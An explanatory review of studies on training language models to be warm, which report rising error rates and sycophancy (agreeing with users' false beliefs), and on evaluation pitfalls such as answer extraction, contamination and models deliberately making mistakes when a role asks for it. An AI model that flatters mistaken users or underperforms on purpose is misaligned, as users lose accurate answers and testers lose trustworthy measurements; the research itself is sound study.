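Companies that want a warm chatbot usually train it to be warm. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. It adjusts the model's weights to make the examples more probable, so the model picks up whatever the examples have in common. If they are warm, but also short and copied from an old chatbot, the model becomes more like them in all three ways, any of which could change its accuracy.

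### Five models trained to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models on warm answers and found that the warm copies made more mistakes. Their paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, appeared in Nature in April 2026 and is the most prominent evidence that a friendly character reduces accuracy.

The training material came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. The researchers sorted the conversations by type of request, such as factual, creative or technical, and drew equally from each type to get 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote every reply in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. They tested the copies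 saved after two passes through the data, because warmth rose little after that.

The test questions came from four sets: 500 each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if the user were asking about a relative), and all 125 from a set about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models replied in free text, and GPT-4o graded the replies against reference answers. It counted a reply as right if any part of it matched the reference, so extra friendly text alone should not have lowered a model's score.

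Warm copies had higher error rates on all four question sets, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that allowed for differences between models and question sets.

The researchers also added sentences about the user to the same questions. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points when the added sentence expressed sadness, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", and shrank to 5.2 points when it expressed admiration for the model. Expressions of anger or happiness did not change the gap significantly.

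When the user also suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is London"), the warm copies' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the gap was 7.6 points when the user stated no false belief. The user's mistake therefore added about 3.4 points, so not all of the 11-point gap is sycophancy.

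### An average of 7 and a headline of 10 to 30

The Nature paper's abstract puts the increase in errors at 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the average of 7.43. The results for each model in the 2025 version explain the difference. The table shows the change in accuracy after warmth training, in percentage points, across the four question sets.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
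|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.25 | −12.96 | −5.24 | −15.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.76 | −11.45 | −4.48 | −10.18 |
| GPT-4o | −4.09 | −2.27 | −6.80 | −6.90 |
| Mistral Small | −15.11 | −9.15 | −13.37 | −13.90 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −9.69 | −20.84 | −13.16 | −27.54 |

The headline range describes the worse cases. Ibrahim and colleagues tested five models in 18 conditions each, for a total of 90 combinations. Only about a third of these show a loss of 10 pp or more, and nearly all of those come from Mistral Small and Qwen2.5 32B. On plain questions, only Mistral Small lost that much. GPT-4o, the strongest of the five, lost about 2 to 8 pp.

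The loss was larger with sad users than with plain questions for the warm versions of both Llama models and Qwen2.5 32B, but smaller for those of GPT-4o and Mistral Small.

With about 1,600 questions per condition, the standard error for one model is roughly 1 pp, so the loss on plain questions is clear for four of the models and indistinguishable from zero for Llama 3.1 8B. It is harder to generalize to other models from a sample of five. Treating the five as a sample from a larger population of models gives an average loss on plain questions of 6.8 pp, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 13.9. For sad users with false beliefs, the average is 14.7 pp and the interval runs from about 5 to 24, so the harm in that situation is more likely to recur in other models.

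### What the controls rule out

A general loss of knowledge does not explain the extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the warm copies on MMLU and GSM8K and found performance close to the originals, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 pp on MMLU. GPT-4o's MMLU score also fell, from 84.3% to 82.2%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so that drop is too large to be chance variation from the choice of questions, though it is small compared with the other drops. Qwen2.5 32B's MMLU score rose by 1.2 pp, while its accuracy on the free-text questions fell by 9.7 pp.

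Warmth training therefore seems to have changed how most of these models answered questions more than which questions they could answer. But the two kinds of test differed in questions and format. MedQA is originally a multiple-choice exam, so the researchers could have given the warm copies the same 500 questions with the options included. If a warm copy picked the right option but named the wrong disease in conversation, it would still have the knowledge.

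Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern, losing 8.6 percentage points on MMLU and nothing on plain free-text questions. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, note that warmth training makes models worse at following multiple-choice formats, which could account for some of the MMLU loss.

The warm copies wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters against 877. Shorter replies were more often wrong, but the error rate rose by only 0.32 percentage points for every 100 fewer characters, so the 143-character difference explains about half a point. After adjusting for length, warmth training still raised the error rate by an estimated 6.99 percentage points, which rules out total length as the main cause. A shortage of content could still be the cause, because part of a warm reply is reassurance, and it may therefore contain less medical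 information than another reply of the same length.

**Refusals.** Training can weaken a model's safeguards, and weaker safeguards might also make it less careful with facts. The warm copies refused the harmful requests in AdvBench about as often as the originals did, so a general collapse of safeguards is unlikely.

Refusals could affect the scores in another way, because the researchers excluded refused questions from the analysis (except on disinformation, where a refusal counted as correct). The original Llama 3.1 70B refused 633 of 14,000 MedQA prompts, and its warm copy refused only 50. If the original tended to refuse hard questions, the warm copy was scored on harder questions. Even if the warm copy got all the extra questions wrong, they would lower its MedQA accuracy by only about 3 percentage points and its average over the four sets by less than 1. The three models outside the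 Llama family refused few MedQA prompts in either version.

**Cold rewriting.** In the most important control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of conditions. Whether training on these conversations harms accuracy therefore depends on the style of the replies.

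However, cold training can also change accuracy. On plain questions, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose by 7.1 pp after cold training, so the cold style seems to have helped that model. Qwen2.5 32B lost 1.2 pp after cold training and 9.7 pp after warm training. If the cold copy is a fair substitute for one trained on unaltered replies, warmth lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 8.5 pp. If cold rewriting also helped Qwen and so hid some damage from the training, the effect of warmth was smaller.

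Two further differences make the warm and cold training runs less closely matched. According to the 2025 version, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so the cold text had been rewritten twice instead of once. When training GPT-4o itself, the researchers also used a lower learning rate for the cold data than for the warm, because cold training was less stable. A lower learning rate would be expected to do less damage whatever the tone.

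**System prompts.** The researchers also tested the warmth instructions as a system prompt, without changing the weights. Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points on plain questions and by 10.3 points with sad users who held false beliefs. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose by 4.4 points on plain questions but fell by 3.7 points with those users. Forgetting can't explain these losses, because the models weren't trained. The extra text in the prompt could explain them, because the researchers didn't compare it with a neutral prompt of the same length.

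The study still lacks a matched control, which would be a copy trained on the 1,617 conversations exactly as ChatGPT had written them.

### The same kind of data without a change of tone

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, October 2026) reports results from model copies trained on unaltered replies. The researchers made three versions of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. One kept the original replies, one used a prompt from Ibrahim and colleagues to make every reply warm, and the "adaptive" one matched the tone to the request: direct for facts and mathematics, firm for mistaken claims, professional for medical or dangerous topics, and warm for emotional ones.

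They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, and a version of Qwen3 8B already trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1 (R1-Qwen3 in the table). The figures are changes from the untrained baseline in percentage points. MASK measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt pressures it to, such as by asking for an article that calls the moon landing a hoax.

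| Test | Llama, unaltered | Llama, warm | Qwen3, unaltered | Qwen3, warm | R1-Qwen3, unaltered | R1-Qwen3, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| HumanEval | +1 | +4 | −13 | −13 | −2 | +3 |
| MASK | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

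TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA were also in the warmth study. Average accuracy on those three tests across all three models fell by 6.3 percentage points after training on unaltered replies and by 5.9 points after training on warm ones. Both drops are close to the 7.43 points that Ibrahim and colleagues attributed to warmth, but here the warm rewriting did not make the drop larger.

Shi and colleagues blame distribution shift, a mismatch between the text a model trains on and the tasks it later faces. ShareGPT consists of long, meandering chats, while the tests ask single questions with exact answers, so training on the chats can make a model worse at the tests. ShareGPT's replies also come from a chatbot that answered without long reasoning. They may have taught the reasoning model to skip its working, which could explain its 27-point drop on GSM8K. This is only a guess, because ordinary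 Qwen3, which can also reason at length, kept its GSM8K score.

Llama's 14-point loss on GSM8K is weaker evidence than it looks. The untrained model scored only 39% in this setup, against 77.1% for the same model in the 2025 version of the warmth study. The test prompts shown in Shi and colleagues' paper require JSON, a data format, with a bare number as the final answer, which may have kept the model from writing out its working. The drop from 39% to 25% could then reflect a change in how the model handled that format.

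Individual entries in the table are also noisy. TriviaQA and MedQA had 500 questions each and MASK had 125. If a fifth of the answers changed between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in score would be 2 pp with 500 questions and 4 pp with 125. The researchers report one training run for each version, so the training seed could explain gaps of several points between the unaltered and warm columns. The seed is less likely to explain why all nine results on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA fell after training on unaltered replies.

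### Data closer to the tests

If mismatch causes the damage, training on better-matched data should avoid it. Shi and colleagues collected 4,803 examples from ten sources related to their tests, including the training questions of GSM8K and MedQA. They had GPT-4o write two versions of the answers, one warm throughout and one using the adaptive tones.

The losses mostly shrank. After warm training, Llama's GSM8K score fell by 1 percentage point and R1-Qwen3's did not change. No model's TruthfulQA score fell by more than 2 points. So a model can learn from warm answers without losing much accuracy on these tests.

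But the new data differed from ShareGPT in more than its subject. It was less than a third of the size, so the models received less training, and they practiced on questions much like those in the tests. Shi and colleagues did not train models on a neutral version of the new data or on a ShareGPT subset of equal size. The result is consistent with distribution shift, but the smaller amount of training might also explain it.

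Tone still affected scores on MASK. With the task-aligned data, the uniformly warm copies scored 27%, 22% and 55%, and the adaptive copies scored 42%, 51% and 62%. The adaptive copies of all three models also scored higher after ShareGPT training. Constant warmth could make a model more willing to assert falsehoods. The gap could equally arise because examples of firm correction make a model less willing to do so, since the warm ShareGPT copies scored higher on MASK than the copies trained on unaltered replies.

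### Warmth by prompt

Shi and colleagues also tested eight system prompts without any training, and some of the results count against their paper's title. GPT-4o mini's GSM8K score fell as the prompts became warmer, from 91.5% with a plain prompt to 89.6%, 87.8%, 86.1% and then 84.6% with the prompt from Ibrahim and colleagues. The 6.9 pp loss on 1,319 questions is far larger than question noise. With a "selective empathy" prompt, which called for warmth only on emotional topics, the model scored 90.4%.

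The plain prompt included an instruction to focus on accuracy, so it was not quite neutral, and part of the decline may come from dropping that instruction. On TriviaQA, the warmest prompt styles had little effect except the one from Ibrahim and colleagues, which lowered the score from 73.2% to 62.0%. That test required the exact answer, so a correct but chatty reply could count as wrong.

In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the same prompt raised the GSM8K score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because a long, detailed instruction led the model to write more working. But it lowered accuracy on a set of medical reasoning problems from 43.4% to 21.7%, and the TruthfulQA score from 74.3% to 57.9%. These losses are larger than any that warmth training caused in this model on TruthfulQA or medical questions, and distribution shift in training can't have caused them.

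Warm prompts did not always make falsehoods more likely. GPT-4o mini's MASK score rose from 12.0% with the plain prompt to 51.2% with the most empathetic one. A prompt that put accuracy first and warmth second raised it further, to 66.4%.

### How far the two studies conflict

Ibrahim and colleagues showed that warm training does more harm than cold training on the same conversations. The topics, user messages and number of examples were the same, so they can't explain the difference. The style of the replies must matter, at least in the two open models, whose warm and cold runs used identical settings. Warmth is the obvious explanation, but the cold replies were also shorter and more direct.

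Shi and colleagues showed that training on ShareGPT conversations can do about as much harm when the conversations haven't been rewritten. This undermines the inference that warmth made the warm copy worse than the original model. It doesn't show that the same happened in the earlier study by Ibrahim and colleagues, because Shi and colleagues trained their models much more heavily. They used about ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate. Ibrahim and colleagues went through their data twice, so Shi and colleagues' models saw about five times as many examples.

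The two studies also share only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which lost almost no accuracy on plain questions in the first study. The larger models that lost accuracy in that study (Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o) have no counterpart in the second.

Both explanations can be partly right. Heavy training on old chat logs probably lowers accuracy whatever the tone, and warmth probably adds errors in some models when a user is upset or mistaken. The prompt results support the claim about warmth, since they involve no training. We don't know how much of the 7.43 pp difference on plain questions is due to warmth.

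Shi and colleagues offer some evidence that sad users do not pose a special danger for warmth-trained models. They added sentences expressing sadness, anger, happiness or desperation before or after questions, and tested both the untrained models and the task-aligned copies. Llama's TriviaQA score fell by 4 pp without warmth training and 5 pp with it, while R1-Qwen3's fell by 4 pp without it and 1 pp with it. But the test used only 200 original questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and these copies had already shown little damage from training.

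### The experiment that would decide

Training models on four versions of one dataset would separate the explanations. The versions would be the original replies, a warm rewrite, a cold rewrite, and a neutral rewrite that changes the wording but not the tone. One model, such as GPT-4o, should produce all three rewrites directly from the originals. The neutral rewrite is needed because the rewriting model's phrasing may also affect what the trained model learns.

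Researchers should train models on 1,617 conversations and on 15,870, with the same settings. They should include at least Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in both studies, and Qwen2.5 32B, which lost the most with sad users. Saving copies of each model at intervals during the larger run would help separate the effect of the number of different conversations from the effect of the amount of training.

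If warmth is the cause, the warm copies should fall while the unaltered and neutral ones stay close to the original model. If distribution shift is the cause, all four should fall by similar amounts. If the unaltered copies stay close to the original model after training on 1,617 conversations but fall after 15,870, both teams have described their own experiments correctly.

The tests should include plain questions, questions from users who say they are sad, and questions from users who state a false belief, because warmth might affect the answers only in the last two cases. Each question should also appear in a multiple-choice version, to check whether a copy that answers wrongly in conversation can still pick the right answer.

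Each version needs several training seeds. With five runs per version and a standard deviation of 2 pp between runs, the experiment can reliably detect a difference of about 3.5 pp between two versions. If the standard deviation were 4.4 pp, as in the Greek reasoning model mentioned earlier, the detectable difference would be 7.8 pp, and the experiment could miss even an effect as large as the published average. Four versions, two sizes and five seeds make 40 runs per model.

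Even a much smaller experiment would help. Ibrahim and colleagues have published their evaluation data and code, and ShareGPT is public. Training Qwen2.5 32B on the unaltered replies, with the original settings and a few seeds, would show whether its 9.7 pp loss depends on warmth.

### Other traits

Training has had smaller effects for other traits. In the copies that Liu and colleagues trained toward Thinking or Feeling, scores on basic tests mostly changed by about a point. In 2024, Wenkai Li and colleagues used the BIG5-CHAT dialogues to train models toward high or low levels of the Big Five traits. They reported better reasoning scores for high conscientiousness and agreeableness, and for low extraversion and neuroticism. As with steering, a difference between high and low settings doesn't show whether one improved reasoning or the other impaired it.

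In *Open Character Training* (2025), Sharan Maiya and colleagues trained models to adopt a range of characters and found little or no effect on common capability tests. Some of the training text came from the models themselves, which should reduce distribution shift. But most of the warm models in the Nature paper also did well on common tests, so good results there are weak evidence of how a model will behave in free conversation with a mistaken user.

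Cheung and Yang changed the users' messages as well as the assistant's replies. They trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on ShareGPT conversations in which GPT-4o had made the users disagreeable and the replies warm but calming. The trained models were warmer than the originals on an automatic measure and gave harmful answers less often in response to prompts designed to obtain them. Ordinary warmth training on ShareGPT conversations made such prompts succeed more often on two of the four models. So the side effects of warmth training depend on the situations in which the training examples show warmth. MMLU accuracy still fell modestly on all four models. The study had no copy trained on unaltered conversations, so the cause of the drop is as uncertain as in the larger studies.

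Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy, can also make it more empathetic. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B this way, with another model scoring its replies mainly for empathy. Its empathy rating on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, and its GSM8K score stayed at 87%. Its TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29%, which is about three standard errors if 15% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Its MASK score fell by the same amount, but that could be chance because the test had only 125 questions. This was a single run. Training a second model the same way for another trait, such as concision, would show whether the TriviaQA loss had anything to do with empathy.

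## Answer format, refusals and memorised questions

An experiment with enough training runs and controls can show that warmth lowers a test score, but not, by itself, that the model has lost an ability. The score will also fall if the grading software misreads the warm replies, if the model declines to answer, or if the trait interferes with answers the model had memorised, all of which a tester can check for.

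### Answers the software cannot read

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 arithmetic questions correctly. After warmth training it still works out the same 800 correct answers, but the extractor can't find an answer in 60 of its replies because of their wording. If 80% of those 60 replies are correct, like the rest, the extractor misses 48 correct answers and the score falls from 80.0% to 75.2%.

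The mistake won't show up in the error bars. With 48 questions lost and none gained, the paired standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so the drop is seven times its standard error.

Leaving the 60 replies out gives 752 right out of 940, or 80.0%. This is correct only because the unreadable replies were right as often as the rest. If the model instead rambles mostly on hard questions, and only 15 of the 60 replies are right, counting all 60 as wrong gives 78.5% and leaving them out gives 83.5%. A model whose ability hasn't changed then seems to have lost 1.5 percentage points or gained 3.5, depending on the rule.

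Published studies differ in how they score unreadable replies. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out of its accuracy figures because it attributes them to the models and not to the extractor. That seems a better reason to count them as wrong. The choice made little difference there, since a hand check of 500 replies found only 1.3% unreadable. *ABCD* (2026) picks a random option when a model gives no answer. On a four-option test, that would turn 60 unreadable replies into about 15 right answers and 45 wrong ones, and readers couldn't tell this from the score.

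A safer practice is to publish the shares of right, wrong and unreadable replies in each condition. If the extractor makes no other mistakes, the model's accuracy lies between the share of right replies and the combined share of right and unreadable replies. For the warm model, this range is 75.2% to 81.2%, which includes the original model's 80.0%, so the result doesn't establish a loss in accuracy.

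Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics, on MATH-500 with several prompts, and their figures allow the same calculation. With the default prompt, the model scored 49.4% and 78.9% of its replies were readable. With a paragraph of meaningless placeholder text ("Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet") before each problem, it scored 68.8% and 84.1% were readable. Depending on how many unreadable replies were right, the true score was between 49.4% and 70.5% with the default prompt, and between 68.8% and 84.7% with the placeholder. Readability could therefore explain the whole gain of 19.4 percentage points only if nearly every unreadable reply to the default prompt was right. Something else probably changed too, and it can't have been a trait, because the text had no meaning. If a trait prompt raised this model's score by 15 points,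 that gain would be smaller than the placeholder's.

The share of replies that can't be read automatically also depends on the test. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that simple pattern-matching failed on 0.1% of replies from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ARC-Challenge, 2.6% on MMLU, 16.1% on MMLU-Pro and 25.2% on GPQA. If a trait seems to harm a model only on hard tests, it may be affecting replies that were already difficult to read automatically.

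### Regrading by hand

The most direct check is for a person to read the replies that the answer extractor could not parse, from both conditions, without knowing which condition each came from. The person should also read a random sample of the parsed replies, because an extractor can return the wrong number without reporting a failure.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, shows how large that error can be. Verma saved one set of Qwen3 8B's replies to the 1,319 GSM8K problems and scored it with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each reply gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a required marker gave 87.87%. The third rule looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign, and used the last number if it found neither. It gave 54.59%, because it often took a number from the middle of the working. This rule almost always returned a number,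 so a count of unreadable replies would have been close to zero. Under such a rule, a trait that led the model to show more intermediate sums could seem to damage its arithmetic.

Another model can check some of the replies. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) used Llama 3 70B to search for the final answer in every reply that the first program had marked wrong. This step can only raise a score, because it skips replies marked right, and some of those are marked incorrectly too. If the correct answer is 2 and the model writes "On day 2, Sally bought 9 dolls", a simple extractor may take the 2 and mark the reply right. Researchers comparing a trait with a baseline should therefore have the second model check all the replies in both conditions.

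*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a hand check of 100 outputs per model, which found at least 98 correct extractions for each model. A sample this small gives limited assurance, because even a perfect result would be compatible with an error rate of 3%, which is larger than many reported trait effects.

### Replies cut short and letters scored too early

A trait that changes the length of replies can change how many finish within the token limit. When Verma limited Qwen3 8B to 256 tokens per GSM8K problem, the software cut off 59.2% of replies and the score was 51.55%. With 512 tokens, it cut off 3.0% and the score was 92.04%. With 1,024 tokens, the figures were 0.2% and 93.18%. Replies averaged about 290 tokens when they had room to finish. At the 256-token limit, a terse character could score much higher and a chatty one much lower, with no change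 in arithmetic ability. At 1,024 tokens, the two would score almost the same.

Some tests avoid having to extract an answer from the written reply by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters at the start of the reply. This assumes the reply would begin with a letter. When Verma applied this method to chat-formatted MMLU questions, Qwen3 14B scored 21.1%, compared with 77.2% when it wrote out its answers. The gap was 12.6 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B.

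A role could cause the same problem by changing how a reply begins. Hu and colleagues compared letter probabilities on MMLU and found that matching expert roles lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 22 pp and Mistral 7B's by 1.4 pp. Verma tested no roles, so the resemblance is only a clue. Letting Llama write out its answers with and without a role would show how much of the 22 pp drop comes from the scoring method.

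### Baselines below the published score

A faulty setup often lowers the baseline as well, so a tester should compare the baseline with the developer's published score or an independent one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu did this for seven widely discussed papers on training models to reason. Most of the papers reported a score for the starting model that was well below its official score or its score on a standardised test. In quite a few, even the trained model scored below the starting model's properly measured score. Chandak and colleagues list incorrect answer formats, poor answer extraction, unsuitable temperatures and short token limits among the likely causes.

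When such a fault lowers the baseline, any change that fixes it looks like better reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K baseline of 39%, which rose to 65% under a warmth prompt, needed this check. Two careful setups can differ by a few percentage points, but a gap of 20 points or more needs an explanation before anyone interprets a trait effect of 5 points.

### Refusals and feigned mistakes

A model with a timid character may reply that it isn't sure and suggest asking a teacher. Most graders count that as wrong. In this invented example, the timid model declines 120 of 1,000 questions and answers the others as before:

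| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Timid | 740 | 140 | 120 |

The score falls by 6 pp. The baseline got 60 of the 120 declined questions right and 60 wrong. Its accuracy was 50% on these questions and 80% overall, so the timid version declined questions on which the model was less reliable. Many users would prefer the timid version, but it would rank lower on accuracy alone.

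Counting non-answers takes some care, because a hedged response such as "I'm no expert, but it's 42" still gives an answer, while a long discussion may never commit to a number. Checking the responses by hand can settle such cases.

A model can also give wrong answers because its role calls for them. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) told models to play a strong or a weak mathematics student on 100 GSM8K problems. The weak student's description listed careless errors, low confidence and counting on fingers, and included the instruction to "make realistic mistakes". In a further condition, the model revised its first reply to fit the role better. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

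| Model | No role | Strong student | Weak student | Weak student, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 78.0 | 46.3 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 97.0 | 79.3 | 74.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 97.7 | 74.0 | 27.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 72-point drop is among the largest in the research on traits, but the model lost no ability, since it scores 99% without the role. The researchers also had models mark each sign of weakness with a comment, such as "Miscalculation" beside a wrong sum, which lets a tester count staged errors.

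Milder roles have much less effect. Senthil Kumar and colleagues first tried a single sentence about below-average performance and found that it left the outputs unchanged. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, gave newer models 750 reading questions from Norwegian schools and told them to answer as a typical fifth-grade pupil who "may not always answer correctly". GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 98.5%, while real pupils averaged 68.7% and random guessing would score 37.8%. The role therefore can't have lowered either model's score by more than 2.6 percentage points. This makes feigned ignorance a likely explanation for lower scores when a prompt asks for mistakes, and a weaker one when it only mentions a humble character.

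If a prompt produces the trait, the tester can remove the prompt and see whether the right answers return. A trait trained into the weights is harder to remove, so the tester has to rephrase the test, for example by telling the timid copy that this is an exam and every question needs an answer. If the right answers return, the training changed the model's habits and left the ability in place. If they don't, the ability may be gone, or the tester may not have found the right prompt.

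### Several attempts at each question

Another test of retained ability is to let the model try more than once. The measure *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a question is right. To estimate it, the tester samples n answers, counts the c that are right, and calculates:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. With 10 answers, 3 of them right, and k = 5, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. The tester then averages over the questions.

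Suppose a trait lowers a model's chance of success from 80% to 40% on every question. The ordinary score halves, but pass@16 stays above 99.9%, because sixteen failures in a row are very unlikely at either rate. The model can still find the answers, but less reliably. If the trait had instead left the model unable to solve half of the questions, pass@16 would have fallen to about 50%.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge gains against the starting model's pass@16, which they treat as a plausible upper bound on what that model could already do. A trained model that scores below this bound may only have become more consistent.

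The test works poorly when guessing is easy. On a four-option question, sixteen random guesses include the right letter 99% of the time. The test is better suited to problems with open numerical answers. Both conditions need the same number of attempts (k). The test can also miss an ability that a role suppresses, because a model told to make mistakes may make one in every attempt.

### Ceilings and floors

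OpenAI o1's results also show a ceiling effect. The model answered 99 of the 100 problems correctly without a role, so the strong-student role could have added at most one correct answer. A larger test helps, but the possible gain can still be small. A model that scores 97% on GSM8K gets about 40 of the 1,319 problems wrong, so a trait that fixed half of those errors would raise the score by only 1.5 percentage points.

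A trait can greatly change a model's manner without changing an accuracy score this high. GPT-4o rated how much o1's replies as a strong student differed from its replies as a weak one, and the average rating was 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 3. The accuracy may have stayed the same because the role didn't affect o1's reasoning, or only because the problems were too easy to reveal a difference.

Near the level of guessing, the problem is reversed, and a real loss of knowledge may not show in the score. If a model knows a share a of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, its score is a + (1 − a)/4. A score of 31% then corresponds to knowing 8% of the answers, and losing all of that knowledge would lower the score by only 6 pp. GPQA's main set has 448 questions. If 30% of the answers changed between right and wrong, the smallest reliably detectable change would be 7.2 pp, so even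 a total loss could go undetected.

A tester can avoid both limits by using questions that the baseline model gets right between, say, 20% and 80% of the time. The runs used to choose the questions must be separate from those used in the comparison, or chance will produce an apparent effect. For example, if a model has an even chance on each question and the tester keeps only those it got wrong, the model will get about half of them right on a second run, even with no intervention.

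### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It is common because developers train models on vast amounts of web text, which includes the tests. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit of Llama 2 that found significant contamination in more than 16% of MMLU. It also notes that people quickly copy new tests into forums and other datasets, so a test stays out of training data only for a while.

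In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested for contamination by writing GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The same year, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used GSM-Symbolic, the set of GSM8K templates with changeable names and numbers. Most models did worse when only the numbers changed, which should barely affect a model that had learned the general method.

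A test that changes only the numbers in a question can miss a model's dependence on familiar wording. Shao and colleagues give examples in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B used much the same code to solve a problem after its numbers changed, but stopped using code when they retold the problem as a different story.

More recent tests measure memorisation directly. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could write the rest word for word. The table gives the percentage of problems completed exactly.

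| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of each problem's text, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. It could hardly have worked out those answers without the full questions. The newer tests serve as a control because they came out after the models.

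Completion rates depend on how much of each problem the model is shown. Given the first 80% of the text, Llama exactly completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 16.7%, although neither can have seen them in training. Competition problems often have predictable endings, so a low completion rate isn't evidence of memorisation.

Other methods check whether a model assigns suspiciously high probabilities to the text of a test. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) warns that later reinforcement learning can erase this signal, and that contamination includes more than exact copies. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares four approaches and concludes that none covers every type of contamination. It recommends that an audit record the detector's false-alarm rate and the time from the test's release to the model's training cutoff.

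### Gains from random rewards

A dispute that began in 2025 shows how far contamination can mislead researchers. It is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the right ones.

When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards, its score on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 pp. It rose by 24.1 pp when they rewarded only wrong answers and by 21.4 pp when they assigned rewards at random. For most models outside the Qwen family, the incorrect and random rewards did little or lowered their scores.

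Their explanation is that training strengthened a useful habit. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its replies, without being able to run it, and it was right more often when it did. After training with useless rewards, it wrote code in about 90% or more of its replies. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 percentage points with no training.

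Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to memorised answers. They wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions, which no model can have seen, and repeated the training on those. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. But long sums with decimal answers are quite different from competition problems, so a habit that helps with one might not help with the other.

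They also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's baseline score on MATH-500 was much higher without the official chat template, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back up to that level. Format and contamination can therefore inflate the same result.

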